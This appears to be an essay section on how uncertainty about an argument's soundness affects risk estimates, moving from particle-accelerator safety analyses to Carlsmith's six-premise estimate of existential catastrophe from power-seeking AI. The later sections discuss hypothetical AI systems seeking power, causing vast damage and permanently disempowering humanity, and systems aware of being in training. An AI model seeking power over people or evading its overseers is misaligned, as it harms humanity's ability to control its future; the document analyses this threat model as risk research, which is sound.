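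A report can give an extremely small probability without being that reliable itself. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a disastrous black hole. Even if the argument behind this figure had only a one-in-a-billion chance of being flawed, and a flaw led to disaster only one time in a billion, the risk would be 10⁻¹⁸, or 10²² times as high as 10⁻⁴⁰.

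Using the worst plausible value for every input doesn't protect against such flaws, as Ord and colleagues note, because those values still go into the same argument. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion does help. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the accelerator for combining several arguments. According to that analysis, black holes would decay, any that didn't would keep an electric charge that makes them easier to rule out, and old stars would not have survived if stable, neutral black holes were dangerous.

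### What a flaw leaves unknown

The formula needs a probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument, and Ord and colleagues concede that people have "very little idea" of its value. An analyst who uses bounds can enter 0 to 1. Here are the results for an estimate of one in a million and a 0.1% chance of a flaw:

| Probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
| --- | --- |
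| 0.1% | 2 in a million |
| 1% | 11 in a million |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 1 in a million to 0.1% |

With total ignorance, the upper bound is about a thousand times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. Reducing the original estimate to one in a billion would still leave the upper bound at about 0.1%.

Critics can object that assuming total ignorance is too pessimistic, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion and many flaws are small. For example, one influential safety analysis of the RHIC, an earlier American accelerator, put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. In 2005, when the machine had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the reasoning. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but no one would have been around to observe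 the Earth if it had been destroyed. Correcting for this gave a lower estimate, below one in a trillion per year.

Castle Bravo shows the opposite, since the missing reaction nearly doubled the largest expected explosion. These two cases can't establish how often a flaw leads to disaster, but an analyst can look for evidence that doesn't depend on the flawed argument. Suppose the two-barrier system has met 300 demands without harm. Whatever the model left out, this record gives a 95% upper limit of 1% on the probability of harm per demand. If the analyst accepts that limit and gives the model a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the overall upper bound is 0.999 × 0.002 + 0.001 × 0.01, or about 0.002. The bound was 0.003 under total ignorance about the probability of harm if the model is wrong.

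Total ignorance is therefore a sensible starting point only when no such evidence exists. Unprecedented catastrophes often lack this evidence, because the years without one came before the technology that might cause it.

Another objection is that allowing for uncertainty about an argument could lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues agree that this is generally true. But an estimate of one in a million can fall by at most one in a million, so almost any other value would raise it.

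People also worry that the formula would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. This reply works for precise probabilities but not for bounds, because two risks that could each have any probability from 0 to 1 don't cancel. An analyst who uses bounds should ask for a plausible mechanism before reserving any mass for a flaw's worst consequences.

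### Carlsmith's six premises

Correcting for flaws matters most when the original estimate is tiny, but *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". One of the best-known estimates comes from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith estimates the probability that AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at powerful tasks such as scientific research or hacking, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

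He estimates the probability of each premise on the assumption that all earlier ones are true. The last column widens each estimate by 15 percentage points either way, with a ceiling of 100%:

| Premise | Estimate | Widened range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 50–80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 65–95% |
| 3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 25–55% |
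| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50–80% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 25–55% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 80–100% |
| All six | 5.1% | 0.8–18% |

Carlsmith reports the product of his premises' probabilities as about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without giving new values for the premises. Small changes would be enough, since raising premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 56% each brings the product to 10%.

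The 15 points are arbitrary, but Carlsmith's own tests also gave wide ranges. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the result varied from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

The widened range still depends on the assumption that six premises are the right way to divide the question. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they aren't, and that the probability of catastrophe could then be anything from 0 to 1. The lower bound becomes 0.9 × 0.8% = 0.7%, and the upper bound becomes 0.9 × 18.4% + 10% = 27%. If the safety limit lies between those values, the range doesn't show whether the risk exceeds it.

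The 10% is as hard to justify as the mass on "other". If it were 20%, the upper bound would be 35%. If it were 0.1%, the rate Ord and colleagues use in their example, the bounds would hardly change. But that rate is too low for a forecast that covers decades and relies on loosely defined concepts. Carlsmith warns that his premises aren't precise enough for a real forecast and asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly".

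### Routes the premises leave out

The product of the six numbers is the probability that all six premises are true, but a catastrophe could happen even if some of them are false. Carlsmith notes that somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or that a system that lacks one of the listed abilities might still seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, and he calls estimates based on his premises lower bounds.

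He also deliberately excludes catastrophes that don't involve AI systems seeking power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes several. People could use AI to make biological weapons or to establish a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. Institutions could also come to rely on AI so heavily that humans gradually lose control of their future, even if no single system behaves badly.

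Several routes to catastrophe can be real at once, so the analyst adds their upper bounds instead of taking their envelope, as for separate hazards at one plant. If the excluded routes had a combined probability of up to 5%, the upper bound of 18% would rise to about 23%. Grey and Segerie note that some scenarios belong to more than one route, but counting them twice can only make the upper bound too high.

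The lower bound would remain at 0.8%, because adding routes can't reduce the total. Jackson and colleagues report from their workshop that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on AI risk, since they cover only some scenarios and there is no objective test of how many scenarios are enough. But a product of estimates is a lower bound only if the estimates aren't too high. If the probabilities given to Carlsmith's premises are too high, the risk from omitted routes may not make up the difference.

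### Whether multiplying premises understates the risk

Critics argue that splitting a claim into many premises makes it look less likely than it is. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. One cause is that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% can't give a conclusion with ten premises more than 35%, or one with twenty more than 12%, however strong the evidence.

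Another cause is that forecasters may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Premise 5 assumes that AI systems that seek power have already caused more than $1 trillion of damage, and a forecaster who still pictures today's world will give a number that is too low. If Carlsmith had put each of the last five premises 10 points too low, the corrected product would be 11% (with premise 6 capped at 100%). That is close to his later estimate, although he doesn't attribute the change to this error in his note.

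Carlsmith accepts that these biases are possible but replies that some events really do require many things to happen, and that a forecaster who estimates the conclusion directly can overlook this. Carlsmith also argues that a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better.

As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is again about 5%. He also reversed the premises to estimate the chance that things go well, and got about 95%. He doubts that this does much to remove the biases, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises, and so the agreement between his versions is weak evidence for the estimate.

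Other errors could make Carlsmith's estimate too high. He has a general sense that such specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong. He adds that the people he discusses the subject with most are far more worried about it than average. He tried to allow for both doubts in his numbers but found it difficult. Adjusting the product upwards for the multiple-stage fallacy would address only the errors that make it too low.

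A different set of premises would be a better check if someone else had drawn it up independently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also divides the argument about power-seeking AI into separate claims, including the claim that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training. But it matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises and calls them closely related, so it probably shares his omissions. Forecasters who hadn't seen either list could choose their own steps or estimate the conclusion directly. A large gap between their results and his would show that the choice of steps matters, but not whose steps were right.
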